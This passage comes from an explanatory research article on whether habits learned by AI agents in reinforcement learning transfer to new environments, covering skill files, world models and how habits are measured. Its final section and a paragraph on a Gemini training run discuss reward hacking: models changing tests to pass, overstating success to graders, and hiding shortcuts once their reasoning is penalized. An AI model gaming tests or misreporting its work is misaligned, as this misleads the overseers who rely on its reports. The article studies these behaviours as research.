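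Doubling the number of distinct worlds, such as different code repositories, apps or websites, removed about 26% of the reducible error (α = 0.44). Doubling the number of variations in the commands, feedback and scoring removed about 18% (α = 0.28), and doubling the number of rollouts of the same tasks removed only about 7% (α ≈ 0.11). Agents trained in a single environment, like those of Xi and Liu, are therefore close to the worst case for transfer.

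Adding new worlds helped more than adding new interfaces, which seems to count against the idea that interfaces are the main obstacle. But a new repository or app also brings new facts and new kinds of problem. He et al. also tested on unseen worlds in only some of their domains.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, applied GRPO to about 2,000 tasks from a pool of some 1,000 synthetic tool environments. This training raised scores on two outside benchmarks, by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas and 9.8 points on Tau2-Retail.

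### Knowing how systems respond

Besides habits, agents may also learn general knowledge about how computer systems behave. In most systems, a missing file causes an error, a failed installation makes later commands fail, and a change made in one step is still there in the next. Unlike a domain fact, this knowledge isn't tied to one subject.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a world model to test whether such knowledge transfers. A world model receives the history of an interaction and an agent's next action, and predicts the environment's response. Unlike an agent, it doesn't choose actions. The team used reinforcement learning to train a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on terminal interactions alone, then tested its predictions in four domains. Another language model graded each prediction against the real response.

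| Domain | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 | +14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | +11.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | +11.8 |
| Tools connected through MCP, a standard protocol | 53.5 | 58.5 | +5.0 |

The other domains showed much of the improvement seen in the terminal, even though search results look nothing like shell output. The Qwen Team concludes that training strengthened general knowledge of how environments react to actions and how errors spread. If so, some of the transfer that researchers attribute to agents' habits could come from better predictions of what a command will do.

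The gains in the other domains should be interpreted cautiously because they appeared within the first 10 training steps, which is very little time to learn how search engines behave from terminal sessions. The starting model had no world-model training, so it may first have learned to write a plausible machine response of the right length and format. This could have raised its grades, which covered format, realism and completeness as well as factual accuracy. Training could also have made it easier for the model to use knowledge it already had, as in the experiments on recalling facts.

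The team's evidence about agents comes from a different run, in which world-model training covered other domains besides the terminal. They then used that model as an agent, with no further training. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 62.3 to 71.3 on BFCL v4, a test of calling software functions that the training data did not cover. When the agent predicted in its reasoning what an action would do, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

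The habit of predicting before acting may not help an agent that lacks domain knowledge. In one example, an agent had this habit both before and after world-model training. It had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server, Postfix, rejected the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the agent wrongly predicted that Postfix decides where to send a message before it checks whether the recipient exists, and it kept changing the wrong settings until time ran out. After the training, it predicted the correct order, changed the list of valid recipients and solved the task.

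## How far a procedure is tied to its domain

The agent that struggled with the mailing list already had the habit of predicting what its actions would do, but it didn't know Postfix's order of operations. Other general habits also depend on knowledge that usually comes from the domain. To check a result, an agent needs a standard of correctness to compare it with. To ask a useful question, it needs some idea of which answers would change its plan.

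### Checking a database migration

Suppose an agent has to move 10,000 orders from an old database to a new one. The old database stores prices as whole numbers and the new one stores them as decimals, so the agent divides every price by 100, turning 4999 into 49.99. It then confirms that both databases contain 10,000 orders, that no price is missing, and that the new total is exactly one hundredth of the old one.

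But 200 of the orders are in yen, which has no cents, and the old database stored those prices in whole yen. An order for ¥5,000 is now listed at ¥50. The checks all passed because they tested whether the agent had divided correctly, not whether it should have divided. Looking at 20 random orders would give it only a 33% chance of seeing one in yen, and it would still have to notice that the price was wrong. An agent that knew the old database uses the smallest unit of each currency could find the mistake with one query.

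The benefit of checking therefore depends on what the agent knows. Suppose it gets 20% of migrations wrong and can repair any mistake it notices. If general checks catch half the mistakes, checking raises its success rate from 80% to 90%. If knowing the database's rules lets it catch nine in ten, the rate rises to 98%. In the toy model of training described earlier, a habit spreads faster when its advantage is larger, so reward should strengthen checking most where the agent is best able to recognize its mistakes.

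The agent could learn the rule during the task by reading the code that prints invoices, or by asking whether any of the currencies lack cents. But this works only if someone has written the rule down or can explain it, and if the agent has some idea what to look for.

### General and task-specific instructions

Training stores habits and facts together in a model's weights, and nobody can simply delete one and keep the other. They are easier to separate in written procedures, such as the "skills" that many developers now give agents as text instructions in the prompt.

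In *SkillRL*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the instructions in an agent's prompt into general and task-specific ones. OpenAI's o3 wrote them after reading successful and failed rollouts. General instructions included searching systematically and stopping only after verifying that the task was complete. One task-specific instruction, for household tasks with two objects, was to secure the first before looking for the second. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples of how to use the instructions, then trained it with GRPO, keeping the instructions in the prompt.

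| Text in the prompt | Success in ALFWorld | Success in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| General and task-specific instructions | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| Task-specific instructions only | 76.8% | 61.4% |
| Raw rollouts instead of instructions | 61.7% | 50.2% |
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |

Without the general instructions, the agent did no better than one trained with ordinary GRPO and no instructions. Xia and colleagues took the GRPO figures from earlier work, so small differences in performance may come from the set-up. The table also has no row for general instructions alone, so it is unclear whether they would have been enough or whether the two kinds work only in combination.

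"General" here means useful for every type of task in one environment. For example, "Prioritize Core Keywords" is a general instruction for WebShop, but it doesn't help with household tasks, which involve no search bar. The experiment therefore compares broader procedures with narrower ones, and does not isolate habits that would work in any environment.

During training, o3 added 45 instructions to address the agent's failures, bringing the total from 55 to 100. Of the new instructions, 37 were task-specific. This may be because the agent mostly lacked knowledge of the particular task when it failed, but o3 received the failures sorted by task type, which probably encouraged specific advice.

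### Published skill files

Programmers share large numbers of skill files online. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 of them, each on ten programming tasks in a real code repository. They derived the tasks from the files, which should have favored the files. They ran every task with and without the file, using four combinations of agent software and model. Adding the files raised the average share of tests passed from 76.6% to 76.9%.

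Four files appeared to help, two appeared to do harm, and the other 92 had no statistically detectable effect. Ten tasks per file can easily miss a moderate effect, so some of the 92 may have had one. Some of the six apparent effects may also be due to chance, since about five of 98 useless files would appear to help or harm at the usual 5% threshold. The two largest effects, a gain of 17.7 points and a loss of 17.0, are probably real because they had the same direction in all four combinations.

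The file behind the 17.7-point gain explains how to use Viper, a library that reads configuration settings. Agents given the file used Viper in all 40 runs, compared with 20 of 40 without it. Agents without the file often wrote their own code instead. They had the habit of testing, but they tested against the wrong standard, so the code passed their own tests and failed the benchmark's.

Another skill file, about a repository's testing program, gave GPT-5.4-mini the habit of installing the program when it was missing and running the tests. Without the file, the model installed the program in only four of ten tasks and usually submitted its code untested. With the file, it installed the program and ran the tests in all ten, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations of agent and model already installed the program in nine or ten tasks without the file, and the file did not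 consistently help them.

Specific details in a skill file can also mislead an agent. One task asked for four files in a folder named `ci`. Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks without a skill file, but when given one, it copied a template that used a different folder and failed 14 checks. Han and colleagues found missing or misplaced files in a third of the cases where a skill file lowered the score by at least 50 points.

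### Rules that survive a change of repository

In *XRepoSkill*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions that would still be useful in an unfamiliar repository. They started with 6,000 recorded attempts from 12 models, each of which had tried to fix the same 500 problems in Python code. A language model compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem and proposed rules to explain the difference.

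For each rule, such as running the failing test before editing any file, the language model also wrote a small check of whether an attempt had followed it. Guo and colleagues used these checks to compare, for each problem, the success rates of attempts that followed the rule and attempts that didn't. If 6 of the 8 attempts that followed a rule succeeded, and 2 of the 4 that didn't, the difference for that problem is 75% − 50% = 25 percentage points. They averaged these differences over many problems.

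Comparing attempts at the same problem adjusts for difficulty, but not for differences between models. Stronger models may follow a rule more often and also succeed more often for other reasons. The test on new repositories avoids this because it compares the same model with and without the rules.

The 36 rules that remained each described a behavior that had appeared in at least two repositories, with file names and other local details removed. For each new problem, the agent's own model chose up to three rules. The rules raised the average success rate of three models from 47.8% to 53.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 33.9% to 44.2% on DeepSWE, a set of longer programming tasks. None of the test repositories had appeared in the recorded attempts, and many used languages other than Python.

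| Rules given to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Success on DeepSWE |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| All rules at once | 48.7% |
| Selected rules, not merged across repositories | 51.3% |
| Selected rules, merged across repositories | 58.4% |

Choosing rules that fit the problem mattered even more than removing repository-specific content. The full method averaged 58.6% over four runs, with a 95% interval of ±2.5 points, so these differences are probably not due to chance.

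The models most often chose the rule to reproduce the reported failure before changing any code, selecting it in 58% of cases. In 40%, they chose the rule to find everything that uses a shared piece of code, including its tests, before changing its behavior. Neither rule contains a standard of correctness for any particular repository, but an agent that follows them can judge its change by whether the failure disappears and the tests still pass. This may be why Guo and colleagues found a clear benefit when most published skill files showed none.

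### Exchanging the instructions between tasks

In *RLHarness*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training an agent with a procedure written for a similar task. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on four tasks that combine images with text. Two involved planning routes on metro maps and travel maps. The other two, from the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing, involved judging the facts in fare disputes and cancelled orders.

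The prompt for each task contained skills, directions for choosing and ordering them, and worked examples. After the agent had completed supervised fine-tuning and 400 steps of reinforcement learning, a stronger model rewrote this text to address the agent's remaining errors. The agent then trained for another 200 steps. In the exchange test, it trained for those 200 steps with the text written for the other task of the same kind.

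| Task | After 400 steps | 200 more, own old text | 200 more, own rewritten text | 200 more, other task's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro maps | 57.50 | 59.00 | 62.00 | 58.25 |
| Travel maps | 43.00 | 47.50 | 50.00 | 42.25 |
| Fare disputes | 49.23 | 51.06 | 65.81 | 43.86 |
| Cancelled orders | 59.49 | 60.37 | 65.51 | 53.72 |

The map scores are the percentage of routes that were entirely correct. The other two are F1 scores, which take into account both the facts the agent missed and those it wrongly reported.

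The agent scored 3.75 and 7.75 points lower on the map tasks, and 21.95 and 11.79 points lower on the Didi tasks, when it used the other task's text instead of its own rewritten text. All four drops were statistically significant over ten runs. The map and dispute scores measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly, but the larger drops on the disputes make sense. A rule against skipping a station that lies between two others is useful on any map. In fare disputes, however, one label applies if the meter stopped within a minute of drop-off and another if it ran longer. The agent can't learn the company's cutoff from a careful reading of the trip record or from text about cancelled orders.

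The losses probably overstate how much a procedure depends on its local content, because the other task's instructions and examples may have misled the agent as well as failing to help it, just as the template misled Claude Haiku. With that text, the agent did worse on all four tasks than with its own old text, and on three it finished below its score before the extra training. A run without any task-specific instructions would separate the effect of misleading text from the effect of losing useful text.

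### What written instructions reveal about weights

Written instructions are only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning puts into a model's weights. One reason is that adding instructions shows only how they change what the model already does, so a habit that training has firmly established can seem worthless when written down. For example, the file on testing looked useless for models that already ran the tests, even though the habit of testing was just as important for them.

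Models also have to learn how to use instructions. When Xia and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning that taught this, success in ALFWorld fell from 89.9% to 65.2%, well below ordinary GRPO without instructions. A habit stored in the weights doesn't need to be read and interpreted, but training may tie it to features of the environment that no one wrote down or can edit out.

Shang and colleagues tested the weights more directly. They took the models trained on metro maps and on fare disputes and tried each on the other three tasks, using those tasks' initial instructions and no further training. Scores rose in all six cases, by 2.5 to 9.9 points. On their own tasks, also with the initial instructions, the two models had gained 37.5 and 27.0 points.

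They describe this transfer as strongest between tasks of the same kind. The model trained on fare disputes fits this pattern, as it gained most on cancelled orders. But the model trained on metro maps gained 9.3 points on fare disputes and only 5.0 on travel maps, so something other than knowledge of maps must have carried over. It could have been a habit of going through evidence in order, or just practice at completing an answer in the required format. The weights were also fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the gains.

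### The same problem in words, graphs and code

The exchange test changed both the procedure and the local rules. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) kept the problem the same and changed only how they wrote it down. Their main task was to find the shortest time needed to complete a set of steps, some of which can happen at once. If preparing a salad takes 30 minutes, making the dressing takes 10 and combining them takes 5, the answer is 35 minutes, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps.

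Researchers wrote each problem in three forms: ordinary language, a graph listing which step leads to which, and a Python function with its inputs. The question always contained all the necessary facts. They trained Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one form and tested them on all three.

Training on graphs or code alone did not reliably improve results on problems in ordinary language, whether the training used GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. After graph training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was given a question about a fishing trip in which buying a pole and buying bait could happen at the same time. It added the times for all six steps, which total 85 minutes, but the correct answer is 80. The model had learned to find the longest path in a graph but didn't apply that method to a problem stated in words.

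Graph training did help when practice in ordinary language followed it.

| GRPO training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy in ordinary language |
|---|---|
| 40 steps on language | 53.8% |
| 80 steps on language | 69.8% |
| 40 on graphs, then 40 on language | 78.2% |
| 40 on language, then 40 on graphs | 43.1% |
| 40 on code, then 40 on language | 38.2% |

The model seems to have learned part of the procedure from graphs but needed practice with words before it could apply that part to them. Training on code did not help, probably because the model had reached only 33.8% accuracy after 40 steps. The benefit may also depend on the model. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, starting with graphs raised accuracy on the same problems only from 61.3% to 63.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

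Learning a second form may also help with a different subject. Lin and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on mathematics, first as Python and then in words. It answered 23.0% of physics questions correctly, compared with 13.5% after an equal amount of training on mathematics in words alone.

### From single operations to new ones

A procedure can also depend on the combinations in which a model practised it. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with data structures such as lists and search trees. They used GRPO to train one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations.

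Training a model on single list operations improved its performance on those but carried over poorly to sequences of operations, while training on sequences improved both. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. An example of a single operation is inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

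Part of the reason is that errors add up over many steps, as in the 20-step task described earlier. Another part is that sequences produce situations that are rare in training on single steps. He and colleagues combine the two in a bound:

chance of failing the sequence ≤ C × error rate on single operations

C measures how poorly the single-step training covers the situations that arise in the sequence. For a sequence of 20 steps, C is at best 20, when each situation is as common in training as in the sequence. With an error rate of 1%, the failure rate is then at most 20%. If one of those situations is five times rarer in training than in the sequence, C rises to 100 and the bound guarantees nothing, so even near-perfect single steps may not be enough.

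This limits the earlier idea that training can assemble a long procedure by improving its steps. The model that learned shortcuts in an artificial language had practised its steps in sequence. In a small test with software tools, He and colleagues again found that practising one function call per request did not carry over well to requests that needed several calls.

Even training on sequences helped only modestly when the test required operations the model had not practised. Some of these tests presented a familiar data structure as a story, for example about scheduling clinic appointments, so the model first had to work out which structure to use. Others involved building a k-d tree, which sorts points by a different coordinate at each level. A model that can keep track of a list through many insertions still has to know which coordinate to compare next.

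## Whether the visible habit does the work

Much of the evidence that training strengthens habits comes from counting how often they appear in models' writing. A count of self-checks, for example, can rise because a model checks its work more often or because it writes more sentences that sound like checking. To tell which has happened, researchers have to look at what the habit changes.

### How researchers count habits

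Most studies give a second language model a definition of each habit and have it label single steps or whole rollouts. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* used GPT-4o-mini to count how often each habit occurred in each response, with a separate question for each habit. Jin and colleagues had a language model read a search agent's whole rollout and answer yes or no to whether each of four habits was present. They report a habit's frequency as the share of rollouts that received a yes.

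Their definition of error recovery has two parts: noting that a search or strategy isn't working, and abandoning it for a new plan. The judge's instructions don't require both. Suppose an agent writes "That search didn't give me the number" and then sends the same query again. The judge could answer yes because the first part fits, even though the agent didn't recover from the error. The judge must also answer no when a habit doesn't apply, so an agent that makes no mistakes gets the same label as one that ignores its mistakes.

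Labelling single steps has similar problems. The labelling prompt in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as reflection only if it refers explicitly to the model's own reasoning, with phrases such as "I should check...", and excludes calculations. Suppose a model works out that 17 × 24 is 408, then divides 408 by 24 and gets 17. The division checks the answer, but without a comment it would count as ordinary arithmetic. The step "I should check this. Yes, 408 looks right" could count as reflection because it has the required wording, even though it doesn't test the answer.

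*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) uses a judge that finds reflection by cues such as "Wait" or "Hold on", then independently assesses whether the step under review was correct. This can expose reflection that doesn't check anything, but it will usually miss checks the model makes without such cues.

### Agreement with human labels

Neither Gandhi and colleagues, who wrote *Cognitive Behaviors*, nor Jin and colleagues report how well their labels match human ones. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, had three experts label 190 rollouts by search agents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

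κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement among the experts had a kappa of 0.811. Agreement with the experts was 0.731 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.754 for GPT-5. If a label applies to half of all steps, chance agreement is 50%, so 0.811 means agreement on about 91% of steps and 0.731 on about 87%. These averages leave out the hardest cases because the experts had cut the labels from 12 to 8 by dropping or merging those on which they agreed poorly.

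Good agreement shows that other people would apply the labels in the same way. Two people could agree perfectly on which steps contain "let me verify" and still not know whether any of those steps affected the answer.

### Rewarding the count

Jin and colleagues measured what happened to the habits in Qwen3-1.7B when they trained it by reinforcement learning without priming. They also tried rewarding the habits directly, with this formula:

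reward = outcome + 0.1 × number of different habits shown

GAIA and HLE are two of their sets of difficult questions.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Checks information | Judges sources | Recovers from errors | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.3% | 18.1% | 39.7% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Plain RL | 25.2% | 9.8% | 11.2% | 16.3 | 3.9 |
| RL with a bonus for habits | 67.3% | 50.8% | 86.5% | 7.8 | 4.4 |

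With plain RL, the GAIA score quadrupled while error recovery fell by more than two-thirds. The agent may have made fewer errors, or it may have corrected them without comment. It may also have become worse at recovering and improved for other reasons. It still failed on over 80% of GAIA questions, so a lack of errors can't be the whole explanation.

The bonus made all the habits in the table much more common, but the agent trained with it did worse on GAIA than the agent trained with plain RL. The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives plain RL a GAIA score of 11.7, which would reduce its lead from 8.5 points to 3.9, or four questions out of 103. On HLE, the agent trained with the bonus did slightly better. The safest conclusion is that a very large increase in visible habits did not bring a matching increase in correct answers.

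Jin and colleagues think the agent learned to imitate the habits superficially to earn the bonus. GRPO makes this easy because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts fail, with four showing two habits and four showing three. The rewards are 0.2 and 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are −1 and +1. A group with four right answers and four wrong ones gets the same advantages under outcome reward alone. So when the whole group fails, a bonus of 0.1 can count as much as success. If the agent answers a question correctly 10% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in 43% of groups.

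However, the low score doesn't prove the habits were empty, because the agent could have made real checks that used up turns without helping. And when the same habits came from priming, final scores were higher than with plain RL.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the open ones would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

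### Silent checks and empty corrections

A habit can also disappear from the text when training doesn't penalize mentioning it. Qwen-2.5-3B, for example, stopped writing out its checks late in training on the number game. Gandhi and colleagues describe this as a change from explicit to implicit checking. Where the model stops should show whether it still compares each result with the target. If it tries several combinations and regularly stops at the first correct one, it must be making some comparison. If it often continues past a correct combination or stops at a wrong one, it has probably stopped checking.

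Pressure to be brief could also lower the count of written checks, because shorter responses have less room for them. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning with a penalty for very long responses. Its scores rose on four tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, and its responses became 30% to 50% shorter. A lower count wouldn't show that such a model had become careless.

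Conversely, a model can write the words of a correction without correcting anything. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the recall of facts, read 40 wrong answers from a version of Qwen2.5-32B that had learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1. In 80% of them, the model used words such as "wait" but never gave up its first hypothesis. In the other 20%, it moved between several answers and settled on a wrong one. Because the sample excluded corrections that led to right answers, these figures don't show how often the model writes "wait" without correcting itself. But a labeller who searched for the word would credit the model with correcting itself in many of these answers where it did not.

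### Cutting the reflection short

Researchers can remove reflection instead of labelling it, and see whether the answer changes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find the places where a rollout reached a possible answer, and defined everything after the first one as reflection. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 places they checked, though this doesn't show how many the language model missed.

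More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Measuring reflection by the gain in overall accuracy makes it look less useful than it is, because a correct first answer leaves nothing to fix. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 2.5 points means reflection removed one error in eight. Defining reflection as what follows the first answer also leaves out earlier checks, made when an error may be easiest to fix.

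When Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared, the models used 24.5% fewer tokens and accuracy fell by up to 2.9%. That drop is close to the whole benefit they measured from reflection, so the text they cut was mostly unnecessary but did add some accuracy.

They also tested how reflection in training data affects a model. They cut correct rollouts after the first, second and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each resulting set of 28 million tokens. Among models trained on rollouts from Qwen3-8B, those trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

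The examples gave the models little practice at correcting errors, since Kang and colleagues chose rollouts in which the right answer appeared more than six times. Still, the experiment shows that a model can benefit from examples of a habit without using it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the reflections taught the models several ways to reach the same answer. Priming could work partly this way too, so a better score after priming doesn't prove that the model is checking its work.

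### Changing one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested how much individual reasoning steps affect the answers of eleven models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how probable its original answer still was. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. A step's score is the average size of its effect on that probability in the two tests.

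Suppose the model gives its original answer with probability 0.95 when a step is intact and 0.94 when the step is changed. If the earlier steps contain errors, those probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20. The two effects are 0.01 and 0.40, and the step's score is their average, 0.205. The step hardly affects the answer when the earlier steps are correct, but the model can use it to recover from errors in them.

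Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

The researchers put errors into the model's earlier steps. In some cases, the model then wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on those errors. They made the model rely more on the check by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations while it processed the check. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of such cases. The wording of the check stayed the same, so this is probably the clearest evidence that a model can write a correct check without using it to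 correct its answer.

Making the model answer immediately can miss the effect of a step such as "let me try another method", which affects the answer only through the steps that follow it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) avoids this problem by replacing a step with an incompatible one and letting the model regenerate the rest. Many of the original steps again appeared unnecessary, but this analysis covered only ten questions.

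The same paper also tried adding reflection. Models rarely made substantial changes after reaching an answer, but prompting them for a richer review fixed 69.3% of the cases where self-correction had previously failed. A plain second attempt would have fixed some of those too, so better reflection may not account for all of the improvement.

### A few corrections may carry the benefit

Averages can hide a habit that usually does nothing but occasionally rescues a solution. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, looked for this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They paused the model at many points while it solved AIME 2025 competition problems, and sampled continuations to estimate its chance of success from each point. In successful rollouts, most self-corrections changed this chance only slightly, some lowered it, and a few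 raised it greatly. Successful rollouts are more likely to include corrections that raised the chance, so the typical correction may help even less than these results suggest.

Wolf and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the difference. Suppose a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 3. Rejecting step 3 rules out everything built on that mistake, while rejecting step 18 still leaves a huge number of other wrong endings. In their mathematical model, a reflection makes the rejected step less likely in the next attempt. If reflection finds errors only in the second half of an n-step solution, the chance of a correct first step doesn't improve during the first 2^(n/2) attempts, or about 1,000 for 20 steps. If it finds the earliest error often enough, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the solution.

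Correcting an error requires the model to stop returning to the steps it has rejected. Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models often return to them, and that these loops explain many failures. The distilled model that wrote "wait" and kept its first hypothesis may have had the same problem. A useful correction finds the source of the error and then changes what the model does, and counting corrections doesn't measure either.

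### Judging agents by evidence and actions

Agents leave more evidence than models that only write, because their queries and the search results are on record. Shao and colleagues used this for SeekBench, a benchmark that scores three things:

- grounding: whether the search results support every factual claim in a reasoning step
- recovery: how soon an agent with poor results obtains clear and sufficient ones
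- calibration: whether it answers when, and only when, it has such evidence

They compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model with examples in its prompt, and four search agents trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1-mini labelled 28,493 rollouts.

The prompted model had the best grounding score, 0.27, ahead of all four trained agents. Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning failed to teach reasoning based on evidence. Their labelling rule weakens this conclusion, because it counts a step that only states a plan as ungrounded. An agent that writes "Next I need to find the director's birthplace" loses points even though it has made no false claim. The rule penalizes agents that plan more, and it probably contributes to the low grounding scores for planning, which were below 0.2 for every agent.

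Agents recovered from poor search results fastest when they refined the query or asked a follow-up question. Repeating a query hardly helped, so an agent that admits failure and then searches for the same thing again would not score well on recovery. However, a correct final answer also counts as recovery, even if the agent never found good evidence, so it is unsurprising that ASearcher, the agent with the best answers, also recovered best.

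The calibration results depend on when agents chose to answer:

| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but never answered | Overall calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| With examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Trained by RL | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Training made agents much less likely to answer without good evidence. This is a change in behavior, not just in wording, but better judgment of evidence may not fully explain it. The trained agents were less likely to answer at any given turn, however good their evidence was, and the overall error barely improved. Search-R1, the most cautious of them, answered without good evidence in 22.6% of rollouts, and in 18.7% it had good evidence but failed to answer.

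Shao and colleagues also gave each trained agent the evidence another agent had collected and asked it only for an answer. Search-R1 scored 3.5 points higher than the original model when both used the original model's evidence, and 5.8 points higher when it did its own searching. More than half of its advantage therefore seems to come from making better use of search results, which a count of its search habits would not measure.

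### A test for whether a habit carries transfer

To show that a habit makes improvement transfer to new tasks, researchers need to vary the habit and the facts separately. They could prime copies of one model with four sets of example rollouts, which contain the habit, facts about the test domain, both, or neither. The habit might be to open a record and compare it with the request before saving a change. The facts could describe an invented system, so that no model knows them from pretraining.

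All four sets should match in length, format, source and share of correct answers. In the examples without the habit, the agent could spend the same number of turns opening records irrelevant to its decision. Every copy would then receive the same reinforcement learning, repeated with several random seeds, in environments where checking increases the reward.

The tests would use held-out environments. Every copy should first get the same short practice with the new commands, so that invalid actions don't hide a habit that has carried over. Researchers should count the habit by what the agent opens and does next, not by what it writes.

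The last step is to disable the habit. The environment could return a blank page whenever the agent opens a record to check it, so the check uses a turn but provides no information. This also prevents silent checking, because the agent can't use a record it never saw. For checks that exist only in writing, researchers could replace the text with something neutral of the same length and let the model continue. They should do the same to passages that aren't checks, to measure how much any interruption hurts performance.

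Here is one possible result, with made-up numbers:

| Priming examples contained | Success in held-out environments | With the check disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Facts only | 26% | 26% |
| Habit only | 30% | 21% |
| Habit and facts | 45% | 28% |

In this case, the habit adds 10 points without the facts and 19 with them, and disabling it removes most of both gains. The habit would then account for most of the transfer, and domain knowledge would make it more effective. If the agents primed with the habit alone stayed at 30% with the check disabled, their examples must have taught something other than the habit, as the reflections in Kang and colleagues' training sets did.

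Reliably distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 30% one takes about 290 test tasks per group, nearly three times the number of GAIA questions that Jin and colleagues used. Some of the tasks should contain a planted error, since checking helps little when the work is already right. If checking improves success, disabling it should lower the success rate mainly on those tasks.

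## Shortcuts and grader-pleasing as transferable habits

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task that is too hard for it. In seven, it writes honest code that fails the tests. In the eighth, it changes the tests instead of solving the problem, and passes. GRPO gives the eighth attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so training makes the shortcut more likely and honest work less likely. If the model ended one of the seven by stating plainly that the task was unfinished, training makes that statement less likely too.

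Looking for how a task is scored and working toward the score is a habit that could raise success in any environment with a flawed test, while changing one particular test file works in only one environment. Suppose the habit raises success by ten points in the ten of fifty environments that have flawed tests and makes no difference in the other forty. In the selection model described earlier, with half of each change carrying over to every other environment, the agent learns to look for flaws almost as fast in the forty sound environments as in the ten flawed ones. The push toward the habit is 5 times the single-environment value in the sound environments and 5.5 times in the flawed ones.

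Guessing a grader's criteria can increase an agent's reward even when the grader is sound, because an agent that guesses well can act to meet them. Overstating success increases reward if the grader relies on the agent's own report and sometimes accepts a false one.

### Cheating and trying to please a grader

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking is the habit of working out what earns reward and acting on it. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that either can occur without the other. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a game-playing agent learned to spin a boat in circles for points, though it had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a language model would be seeking reward without hacking it if it considered writing code that only fits the tests, but solved the problem properly because it expected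 a grader to notice.

Reward-seeking is a better candidate for a transferable habit than a specific exploit, because an exploit may work with only one testing program, while trying to work out what the grader rewards makes sense in any task with a grader. To act on this habit, the agent also needs to know what the particular grader rewards. Researchers can change what is rewarded and see whether the agent's behavior changes to match.

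### Changing what a model believes about its grader

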